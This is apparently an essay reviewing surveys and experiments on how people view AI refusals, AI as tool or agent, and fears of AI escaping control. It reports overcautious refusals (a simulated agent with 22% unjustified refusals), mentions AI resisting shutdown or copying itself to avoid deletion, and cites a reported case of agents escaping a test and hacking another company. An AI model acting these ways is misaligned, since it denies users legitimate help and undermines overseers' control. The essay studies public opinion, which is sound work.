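Some AI systems already refuse instructions, and people can approve of that even if they want machines to rank below humans. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested this with short written scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot does one of three things:

- It complies and lifts the crate, despite the risk of dropping it.
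- It refuses with concern, saying that it is worried that the lift is unsafe and could harm itself or others.
- It refuses and offers an alternative, which is to fetch a dolly (a small wheeled platform) and move the crate that way.

The study used ten scenarios set in places such as hospitals, laboratories and offices, each involving a clearly risky request. Each participant read all ten, with one of the three robot responses picked at random each time, and rated the robot on scales from 1 to 7. Average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it offered an alternative. Participants rated robots that offered an alternative as the safest and those that expressed concern as the most empathetic.

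With only 54 participants, the small difference between the two refusals could easily be due to chance, but the gap of more than three points between refusing and complying is far too large for that. These results may not apply to people in general, because most participants were aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, and about 41% had some previous exposure to robotics.

The design also made refusal look good. Every order was dangerous, so participants never saw a robot refuse to do something harmless. Both refusals came with an explanation, so the study can't show how much of the trust came from each. Participants also judged the robot as outside observers, whereas the supervisor, who has a lorry waiting and thinks the robot is being overcautious, might rate it much lower.

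Kuzmenko and Shvai used the ratings to build a simulation in which software agents learn when to refuse. A simulated person's trust changes after each step according to this formula, in which λ is the share of trust that fades each time:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + gain if the outcome is safe − loss if someone is harmed + gain if the robot explains a refusal

The simulation's trust scores come from its formula, so they aren't new evidence about people. But the simulation does illustrate how caution can burden users with unjustified refusals. An agent that obeyed every command caused harm on 70.2% of the risky ones. A trained agent reduced this to 0.5%, but it refused about 19 times in each simulated run, and 22% of its refusals were unjustified.

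### Which reasons people accept

A robot might refuse because the task is dangerous, illegal or impossible, and a person who accepts one of these reasons may object to another. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should always give its reasons, and that the user should be able to override some refusals but not others. Their paper proposes rules for designers and does not include a survey. Its list of reasons is still useful for sorting out what the surveys have found:

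| Reason for refusing | Example | Should the user be able to override it? |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | The owner wants a sandwich but there is no food in the house | No |
| Danger to the user | A surgeon wants a medical robot to take a risky approach | Yes |
| Danger to others | An industrial robot could injure workers nearby | No |
| Damage to the machine | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
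| Breaking the law | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
| Acting unethically | A user wants to send fraudulent emails | Yes |
| Inefficiency | Another robot will clean up the spill later | In an emergency |

Few people would object if a robot said it couldn't make a sandwich without food, and many want a chatbot to admit when it can't answer. In the PRISM answers, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found it quite common for people to ask AI to say when it was uncertain, and one person told it not to make up an answer it didn't know. People who want accurate information would presumably prefer no answer to an invented one.

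Danger to other people is the best-supported reason for refusing. Participants in the crate study trusted robots that refused dangerous orders, and most Americans in the YouGov poll opposed AI giving instructions for making weapons. Some people in the PRISM survey made similar requests, including one who asked AI not to help terrorists. Slavkovik and colleagues give a good argument for taking this choice away from the user. The workers near an industrial robot haven't agreed to the risk, so the operator can't accept it for them.

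The same argument raises a problem for one of their other rules. The victims of fraudulent emails haven't agreed to anything either, yet the rule lets a user override an ethical refusal if they understand what they are doing and accept liability. The user's liability does little for a pensioner whose savings have already been sent abroad. The YouGov result on weapons suggests that most people would want the AI to keep refusing when a stranger could be badly hurt, even if the user accepts liability.

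Opinion is more divided when the only person at risk is the user. Some people in the PRISM survey wanted AI to warn users about upsetting material or to encourage those in distress to seek help. Others wanted to override the warnings and judge for themselves. One person wrote that a book with detailed information about suicide methods had reduced their suicidal thoughts. The same person described their frustration when a chatbot, presumably to protect people, refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

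People resent refusals most when they see no real danger to justify them. Some PRISM survey respondents complained that AI output was "watered down", or described the limits on it as censorship or political correctness. One reported that an AI had flagged their fiction. Participants in the OpenAI study who supported adult erotica likewise saw no reason to stop consenting adults from reading it.

These complaints came from a small minority. In the PRISM survey, 162 of the 1,500 people mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what an AI will say or do. Of these, 106 wanted them, 18 had mixed feelings and 38 (less than 3% of the whole sample) rejected them. Others might well object if an AI refused them something they needed, because it is easy to support limits in general before running into one.

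People are probably more likely to accept a refusal if the AI explains it or offers an alternative. A robot that refuses to lift a crate but offers to fetch a dolly still gets the crate moved. But a helpful tone won't satisfy someone who thinks the AI should not have refused. If a chatbot refuses to write a novelist's murder scene, offering to write a different scene is unlikely to make the novelist feel better.

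### Reporting the user

Besides refusing, an AI system could report its user. After refusing to lift the crate, the robot could tell a safety inspector what the supervisor had ordered. People who approve of the refusal might not approve of the report, partly because a mistaken report would do more harm than a mistaken refusal. If an AI mistakes a crime novel for a real murder plot, refusing to help would waste an afternoon of the novelist's time, while reporting her may bring the police to her home.

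The robots in Kuzmenko and Shvai's scenarios never reported anyone, and none of the ten examples that Slavkovik and colleagues discuss involves reporting a user. The PRISM answers are weak evidence that some people would object to this, since 30 of the 1,500 asked for privacy and only four wanted less of it. But someone who values privacy might still want an AI to raise the alarm about a bomb.

An experiment could describe the same dangerous order to all participants and randomly vary whether the AI refuses, warns the people in danger or informs the authorities. It should also vary how sure the AI is that the user means harm. Many people would presumably welcome a report about a real murder plot, but they might not want an AI in their homes that calls the police whenever it suspects a crime.

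## Do people see AI as a tool or as something with aims of its own?

"AI should obey" is a wish about how machines behave, while "AI is only a tool" is a belief about what they are, and a person can hold either without the other. A dog owner wants her dog to obey because she knows it has aims of its own, such as catching the neighbour's chickens. A driver may think of his car as a mere machine and still want it to refuse to start when he is drunk.

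A large majority of Americans in 2021 wanted AI to be subservient, but they did not necessarily see it as a tool. Some may have wanted obedience because they thought AI could have aims that clash with theirs. How people respond to a warning depends more on what they think AI is than on whether they want it to obey. The idea of a system resisting shutdown sounds far-fetched to someone who sees AI as a tool, but may seem quite plausible to someone who thinks AI can have aims of its own.

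Some evidence suggests that people still want control over AI when they picture it as more than a tool. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked respondents to imagine an AI that they were confident had subjective experience, meaning that it perceives and feels things from a first-person point of view. Strong majorities of both groups thought this AI should be accountable for its actions and treat others well, but autonomy and political rights such as voting were among the least popular things to grant it. This evidence is indirect, because an AI that can feel need not have aims that conflict with anyone's.

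### Thinking, feeling and wanting

Surveys need to ask about feelings and aims separately. A chess program, for example, works towards checkmate and counters its opponent's attempts to prevent it, but hardly anyone thinks it enjoys winning. Most surveys of mind perception focus on thinking and feeling. The AIMS survey added questions about aims in 2023, when it asked about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

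Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, report the average ratings, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"):

| Capacity | AI in general, 2021 | AI in general, 2023 | LLMs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 32.7 |
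| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 31.9 |
| Maintaining human-safe goals | | | 45.7 |
| Seeking power | | | 44.1 |
| Having their own motivations | | | 42.8 |
| Deciding their own goals | | | 41.6 |

People saw AI as much better at thinking than at feeling, and all four ratings of AI in general rose slightly between 2021 and 2023. People also seem more willing to attribute aims to chatbots than feelings, as they rated LLMs about ten points higher on deciding their own goals than on having feelings.

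The standard errors imply that individual ratings of whether LLMs choose their own goals were about as scattered as if people had picked numbers at random between 0 and 100. Some people must have given very low ratings and others very high ones, while those who were unsure probably chose something near the middle. The average of 42 therefore doesn't mean that the typical American half believes LLMs choose their own goals. The ratings for seeking power and for maintaining human-safe goals were also nearly the same, but they should have been further apart if most people clearly saw LLMs as either schemers or harmless helpers.

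A minority of people believe that sentient AI already exists. In 2023, 19% of Americans said it did, 42% said it didn't and 39% were not sure. In the Ipsos sample from late 2024, 17% said it did, but the difference could be due to chance.

Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and AI researchers for probabilities, which let people express doubt. The public's median answer was a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, but the average was 16% because a minority gave much higher figures. AI researchers gave a median of 1% and an average of 12%. Both groups expected the chance to rise. The public's median was 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, while the researchers' was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100.

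The public and the researchers differed more on whether a machine needs subjective experience to be capable. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. Someone who thinks a judge must be able to feel may conclude that an unfeeling machine will always be limited, and so never much of a threat. But chatbots have improved a great deal since May 2024, and people who have since used one as a therapist may have changed their minds.

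### What people compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and why they chose it. They recruited about 1,000 people on Prolific in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. To keep out AI-written answers, they disabled copying and pasting and discarded 276 responses that closely resembled ChatGPT's, which left about 11,800.

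Software then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped answers with similar numbers. This produced 50 groups covering about 80% of the answers. The researchers discussed the groups and merged them until they agreed on 20 categories. For example, they combined answers about chefs mixing ingredients with answers about stringing ideas together, and called the result "synthesizer". The software assigned leftover answers to the nearest category if they were close enough, and about 10% of all answers remained without one. These are some of the categories:

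| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change, May 2023 to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a calculator or Swiss Army knife | 10% | No clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | No clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Genie or fortune teller | 4% | No clear trend |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
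| Thief | 0.5% | No clear trend |

No single view dominates. By a rough count, about 35% of the answers were in categories of objects, such as tools, search engines, computers, libraries and mirrors, and another 35% were in categories of people, robots, animals and other beings. The rest are harder to classify because a brain, for example, could be either a clever device or something with a will of its own.

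People can also compare AI to a being without believing it has aims of its own. An assistant does what the boss wants, and a genie grants wishes, although the wisher may regret them. The 57 people in the thief category complained about plagiarism and lost jobs, which are complaints about how companies build and use AI rather than about AI disobeying people. A few answers did suggest that AI has a will of its own, including one that compared it to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous.

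Such answers might have been more common if the researchers had asked what AI is like to live with, because asking how AI works prompts people to describe a mechanism. The metaphors are therefore good evidence of what first comes to mind, but they probably understate how many people would agree that AI could develop aims of its own.

Over the 16 months, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a language model that estimated whether "he" or "she" would fit the metaphor better than "it". "He is a teacher" sounds more natural than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. Comparisons to an obedient servant or a hostile one would both count too. The metaphors also became 41% warmer on another automated measure, while their competence score fell by 8%. These changes suggest that people increasingly thought of AI as a helpful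 companion, which is different from thinking that it might turn on them.

The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, held 25 interviews over Zoom in October 2020 to learn how people reason about AI. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Research Methods and Sample Composition* (2021), the researchers were looking for "cultural models", the often unspoken assumptions people use to think about a subject. They recruited a small but diverse group from across the United States.

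*Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (O'Shea, Conklin and colleagues, 2021) describes two conflicting assumptions people make about AI. One is that AI is virtuous, which keeps people from questioning its biases. The other is that technology competes with people and is working towards taking over. Science fiction partly explains this, but the FrameWorks Institute also points to deeper beliefs about intelligence, humanity and technology. Its researchers found that the public had no clear grasp of what AI is, which would help explain why people can see the same technology as both an impartial tool and a rival.

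FrameWorks wanted to help campaigners draw attention to present harms, such as discrimination by algorithms used in policing and child welfare, so it treated talk of an AI takeover as an obstacle. Someone worried about misaligned goals might have read the same interviews differently. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. FrameWorks did more research with 8,255 people between December 2022 and August 2024, but FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes the purpose of that research as testing better ways to explain AI.

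### Does human-like language change people's views?

If phrases such as "the AI decided" lead people to see AI as an agent, journalists could change public opinion by choosing different verbs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such phrases have this effect on 815 Americans without a background in computer science. They recruited participants on Prolific between January and May 2026 and excluded people who did badly on a reading test.

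Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers randomly assigned them to articles about LLMs or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Each set had a human-like version and a plain version. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how LLMs "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Another 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI.

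The table shows how much the average answers changed, combining the results for LLMs and recommendation systems:

| Outcome | Human-like wording | Plain wording | Warning articles | Bayes factor for no effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about losing control (five-point scale) | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 | 7.1 |
| Confidence in safety testing (five-point scale) | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 | 8.0 |
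| Positive view of AI's effect on society (five-point scale) | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 | 8.2 |
| AI's rank for responsibility (1 = most, 3 = least) | +0.01 | +0.02 | −0.07 | 7.3 |

The human-like wording made almost no difference. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A value of 7.1 means the results were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect as if it had an effect of the sort the researchers considered plausible. They count anything above 3 as moderate evidence, and 12 of the 13 outcomes passed that threshold in favour of no effect. The other outcome, on whether AI could match human teachers, was inconclusive.

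This is fairly good evidence against a large immediate effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. For articles about LLMs alone, the result on losing control was inconclusive. Participants had also spent years hearing that computers "think", and a few carefully edited articles can't undo that. The experiment doesn't show whether long-term exposure to such language changes people's views.

Concern about losing control seems to have fallen in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophe. This is probably because the researchers used different statements before and after the reading. The earlier ones were easy to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones included the much stronger claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Comparing the groups is therefore more informative than looking at the change within any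 one of them. Concern fell by 0.14 points among those who read the warnings, about 0.35 among those who read about LLMs and about 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems, which suggests that the articles' topics mattered more than their verbs.

Answers to the responsibility questions also hint at how people see AI. Participants read about harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer wrong information about allergies, and ranked how responsible the user, the developer and the AI itself were. If everyone strictly saw AI as a tool, they should always rank it last, giving it an average rank of 3. Its average rank was about 2.2, so people quite often blamed the AI more than at least one of the humans. Some may have meant only that the AI caused the harm, as a driver might blame faulty brakes.

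Hou and colleagues also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot. They report that people used more human-like language after reading the warnings. But the Bayes factor was 2.7, below their threshold of 3, so it is too early to conclude that warnings encourage people to talk about AI as an agent.

### Does fear depend on seeing a mind?

Judging by the AIMS results, many Americans see AI as a danger without believing that it is already conscious. In 2023, 75% agreed that AI may harm future generations, but only 19% thought that sentient AI existed. Many of those who saw a danger were presumably thinking of lost jobs or false information, which don't require AI to be conscious, and others may have feared a future AI that they expected to be sentient.

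The metaphor study doesn't show a simple link between human-likeness and fear either. People who gave more human-like metaphors tended to trust AI slightly more. Women, older people and people of colour all gave more human-like metaphors, but women trusted AI less than men did, while older people and people of colour trusted it more. Whether people saw AI as warm and competent predicted their trust much better than how human-like their metaphors were.

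*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether seeing a mind in AI causes fear, because it separates the ability to feel from the ability to act on one's own goals. The researchers recruited 2,702 Americans on Prolific for four experiments about Corion, a fictional AI assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

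In the autonomous version, Corion switches itself on when a cool breeze enters the room and decides to stop doing maths and read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, it stays off until someone turns it on. The sentient version of Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, and the non-sentient version feels nothing. After reading one of these descriptions, participants rated from 1 to 7 how harmful AI in general might be.

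| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived harm | Effect of sentience on perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: autonomy only | 254 | Increase | Not tested |
| 2: sentience only | 256 | Not tested | Increase |
| 3: both varied | 741 | Increase | No clear effect |
| 4: both varied, without naming either concept | 1,451 | Small increase | No clear effect |

In the second experiment, people seemed to be frightened by a machine with feelings, but they may have been reacting to its perceived autonomy. Participants who read that Corion could feel also rated it about 37 points higher out of 100 for autonomy, although the description was about feelings, so they apparently assumed that a machine with feelings would also make its own decisions. In the third and fourth experiments, participants read whether Corion was autonomous, and sentience no longer had a clear effect on perceived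 harm. Pauketat and colleagues point out that the release of ChatGPT may also have changed how people reacted between the second and third experiments.

The same assumption, that feeling and independence go together, could explain one of Dreksler and colleagues' results. They found that 59% of the public thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. The question did not specify whether the AI would have aims of its own, so people who make this assumption would naturally see more danger.

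The evidence that autonomy causes fear is consistent, but the effect is small. In the first experiment it was about half a point on the seven-point scale, or 0.28 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual answers vary). The published statistics imply an effect of about 0.24 in the third experiment and only 0.11 in the fourth, which was the largest experiment. The most direct comparison, between an autonomous Corion without feelings and a Corion with neither autonomy nor feelings, narrowly missed statistical significance in the third experiment and was not significant in the fourth. Pauketat and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people were more afraid of an AI that could both think and feel than of an AI that could only think or only feel, so feelings may still add to fear in some circumstances.

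These experiments may understate how strongly people would react to an AI that copied itself to another computer to avoid deletion, since that is more frightening than an AI that neglects its sums to read about the weather. Participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime, which may have made them feel sorry for it.

Whether people must see a mind in AI to fear it therefore depends on what counts as a mind. People can plainly fear AI without thinking it is conscious. But to fear an AI that pursues its own goals, they must credit it with a mind in a more limited sense, at least the ability to choose and plan. Participants in the first experiment connected independence with having a mind. They rated the autonomous Corion much higher for thinking and feeling combined, even though its description was about independence.

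People who saw more harm in AI were more likely to support bans on advanced AI, but making the fictional assistant Corion autonomous had no clear effect on that support in any of the three experiments that tested it. This is perhaps unsurprising, since few people would ban a whole technology because of how one fictional assistant behaved.

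## How many people fear that AI will escape human control?

When pollsters ask directly, most Americans say they worry that AI will act on its own to harm people. Far fewer name AI when pollsters ask an open-ended question about what could wipe out humanity, although the number who do has grown quickly since 2022.

### When pollsters name the danger

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 American adults conducted from September 16 to 18, 2026. A majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others. People who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways, so some of the worry about AI acting on its own may come from a general dislike of the technology.

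A Quinnipiac University poll later that month made people choose between the two fears. Fifty-two percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it. The 33% doesn't measure how many Americans fear autonomous AI, because many of those who chose misuse presumably fear both.

Polls on human extinction give very different figures depending on which answers they count. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that asked people to rate the risk of various outcomes. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for The Argument, an American magazine, between May 29 and June 3.

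| Source | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very concerned about this | 38% |
| The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| Jain | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The top figure is much higher partly because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, as a mother may be about her toddler falling into the neighbour's pond. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) similarly noted that people who said in an earlier poll that they were concerned about AI ending the human race might have meant that this was likely, that it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it.

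YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. This figure can't be compared with those in the table because respondents may have been thinking of technologies other than AI, such as nuclear weapons.

Far more people expect AI to cause some unintended harm than think it likely to cause extinction. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, which questioned 2,519 adults online in October 2025. About 70% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 11% disagreed. But 52% expected valuable unintended outcomes, so many people must have expected both.

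The same survey included the statement that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", which is close to the tool view. About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. Respondents had first read a description that called generative AI "a tool", which may have encouraged some to agree. People who agreed could still expect unintended harm, since a system that follows an instruction exactly may cause damage that the person giving it didn't foresee. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, and people may now be less sure that AI only does what it is told.

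### When people name the danger themselves

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants more people to know about existential risk from AI, has asked Americans the same open-ended question five times since December 2022. It asks them to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, with the most probable first. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the latest round ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

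An answer counts if AI or something similar appears anywhere among the three events. "Robots" and "computers" count, but "technology" does not. The Observatory recruits 300 American adults who are fluent in English through Prolific. The last column below applies the formula for the difference between two random samples, although Prolific samples are not random:

| Round | Share naming AI | Change in points | Margin of error on the change |
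|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 6.3 |
| Latest, 2026 | 34% | +10 | 7.2 |

The rise from 7% to 34% is far too large to be sampling error. It is less clear that the rise has sped up. The Observatory believes it has, but calls this conclusion somewhat speculative. The share grew by about half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about one point a month since then. But given the margin of error, the latest increase could be anywhere from 3 to 17 points, so a steady rise would also fit the data.

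The Observatory suggests that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" may explain the latest increase. This is plausible, since *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* in The Straits Times reports that OpenAI revealed over the summer that its agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. However, the Observatory's previous round was in December, so the timing alone can't show whether the summer's events caused the increase. The rise does not seem to be part of a general turn against AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

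The Observatory doubts that the 34% is very meaningful on its own. It calls its method rough and says that some participants contradict themselves or don't take every question seriously. People on Prolific also have much more experience of talking to AI than other Americans, so they may have heard more about its dangers. This could make the 34% too high for the country as a whole, but it wouldn't necessarily distort the trend.

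Counting only three events creates another problem. When Existential Risk Observatory published the 24% result, a reader objected that it would count someone as "unaware" if they knew about the risk from AI but considered three other dangers more likely. The reader also pointed out that a place in the top three is weak evidence of how likely someone thinks the event is. One person might list AI third and think it has a one-in-five chance of causing extinction, while another lists it first but thinks extinction is nearly impossible.

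The Observatory replied that these points probably matter little, because most people regard human extinction as almost absurd and very few have three other serious extinction concerns. That may be true, but people can fill three blank spaces without having serious concerns, and someone who writes "climate change, nuclear war, pandemic" has no space left for AI. In a similar British survey by Rethink Priorities, respondents overwhelmingly named three causes.

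A change in the other fears can therefore affect the figure for AI. The first American round took place when Covid was still recent. If fewer people list pandemics now, some may be listing AI instead without having become more afraid of it. The Observatory could check this by publishing how often people named each of the other causes in every round.

The British survey took place in July and August 2024. Rethink Priorities recruited 1,452 adults on Prolific and weighted their answers to match the population on characteristics such as age, education and vote. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. These were some of the results:

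| Cause of extinction | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

The British figure is lower than the 15% the Observatory found in the United States a few months earlier, but the surveys differ in method as well as country. Rethink Priorities weighted its results and used a much larger sample, and its AI category did not explicitly include "computers", while the Observatory's does.

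Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to mention AI the most in the British survey. But they were less likely than voters for left-wing and liberal parties to mention climate change, and Rethink Priorities suggests that this may have left room in their answers for a less obvious concern. Asking voters to rate the danger from AI separately would show whether Reform UK voters fear it more.

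Britons name AI more often when they see it on a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll that let people choose up to three possible causes from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots. Respondents chose about two causes on average, while most people in the Rethink Priorities survey named three, so every cause should have been less common in the YouGov poll. Climate change did fall to 38%, but AI was nearly twice as common as in the Rethink Priorities survey. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the danger plausible only once someone mentions it, or may already believe in it but fear looking silly if they bring it up.

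Rethink Priorities' April 2023 survey of Americans gives some support to the idea that people hold back when asked about AI risk. In the survey, 9% said that AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, but respondents guessed that 18% of the population believed this on average, with a median guess of 13%. People who are embarrassed by a belief may attribute it to others more readily than admit to it. But Rethink Priorities points out that respondents may simply overestimate how many others believe it.

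Unprompted questions can produce figures as high as prompted ones. In the latest American results, 34% named AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting, and 33% called the risk of extinction high when ABC News and its partners asked about it. People in the 34% only had to list AI among three possibilities, and someone who listed it third might not call the risk high.

### What people feared before 2024

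The idea that machines might overpower people was familiar in Britain well before ChatGPT. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal report an online survey of 1,078 British adults. They asked the 85% who had heard of AI whether they had come across each of eight hopes and fears about it in the media or in conversation. Respondents then rated their feelings about each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely it was to come true on a similar scale.

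| What AI might do | Had heard of the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Provide smarter weapons that strengthen the military | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Cater to people so well that they prefer its company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
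| Transform medicine so that people could live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Enhance bodies until people are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

The researchers counted only ratings from 1 to 3 as concern, so the 45% for more powerful computers leaves out people with milder worries. Only 16% thought this outcome unlikely. The researchers called it "Uprising", but the statement respondents read did not mention rebellion or loss of control, so they might have pictured a robot army or just a computer that was better than they were at accounting.

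In the United States, few people considered AI the greatest threat to humanity even after the release of ChatGPT. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults on Prolific to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, then statistically adjusted the answers to represent the population. An estimated 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last among the specific threats on the list. Unlike the Observatory's question, this one did not count people who considered AI the second most likely cause.

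The same people took the danger more seriously when they could judge AI by itself. About 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought so for the next 10 years. In another American survey, by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, though the most common answer was about 1%. These probabilities may not mean much, because the Existential Risk Observatory found that many people gave a number when asked for one, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no existential risk from AI.

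Comparing polls from different years can suggest a trend that isn't there. According to Rethink Priorities, a 2023 YouGov poll found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely that it would. Compared with the 2026 polls, these figures would mean that concern rose to 73% while belief in extinction fell to 27%. More likely, the questions and samples differed. For example, "could potentially threaten human survival" is easier to agree with than "might end the human race". The Observatory's series is better evidence of a rise, despite its small samples, because the question stayed the same.

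### Worry in daily life

Many people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't rank AI among their top political issues. In the poll Jain reports, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not give AI this priority, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and also prioritized AI. Most of the voters who prioritized AI therefore did not say extinction was likely.

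In 2023, 72% of Americans told Rethink Priorities that in their daily lives they worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. People who expected AI to do more harm than good worried more, and this expectation predicted worry better than belief in extinction from AI did. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find job losses easier to imagine than the end of humanity. They may also think more about losing their jobs because they can prepare for it.

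### What people picture

One person can associate AI with several different dangers. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was losing jobs, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks on I-35 around the clock. He also mentioned *Terminator*, the film in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and said that "people relate to that". If a pollster had asked Theusch whether AI worried him, a yes would not have shown whether he meant losing jobs to self-driving trucks or robots attacking humanity.

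Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 25% mentioned robots and about 8% expressed anxiety, although the question hadn't asked about their feelings. Most of the anxious respondents simply wrote something like "scary" or "creepy", but one feared that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. Films may still have shaped how others imagine AI.

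Some people who talk about control mean their own lack of influence over the technology. Theusch said he could do nothing to control AI, which would evolve anyway. In the 2019 British survey, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies that would go ahead whatever the public thought, and one said that governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs" who create AI. That person evidently believed that the developers, rather than the machines, were out of control.

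The CBS and Quinnipiac polls suggest that people worry more about misuse than about machines acting on their own. Some poll questions don't distinguish between the two. In the poll The Pulse of NH reports, 73% saw a high risk of "AI hacking secure computer systems". A respondent could have imagined a criminal telling an AI to break into a bank, or an AI breaking in without anyone's instructions. The poll also found that 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. This is also a loss of control, but it could happen with obedient machines if people came to rely on them for everything.

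Fear of accidents is harder to identify in the results. Most respondents in the Wisconsin survey expected harmful unintended consequences, which could include a self-driving car hitting a cyclist, but also mass unemployment or children who never learn to write. The phrase "acting on its own to harm people" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a machine that hates people or one that hurts them while pursuing some other goal.

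The unprompted surveys have the same gap: they record how many people name AI, but not how those people think it would kill everyone. Someone who writes "AI" might be thinking of a robot uprising, or of a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus. The follow-up question "How would that happen?" would distinguish these fears, and the answers from 300 participants would not take long to read.

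The way pollsters describe AI may also affect how people picture it. A Monmouth University poll in early 2023 described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". In that poll, 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities survey a few months later. Rethink Priorities suggests that the description may have led people to imagine a hostile machine. But the two polls also offered different answer options, so the description may account for only part of the gap.

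## How do public intuitions differ from specialists' worries about misaligned goals?

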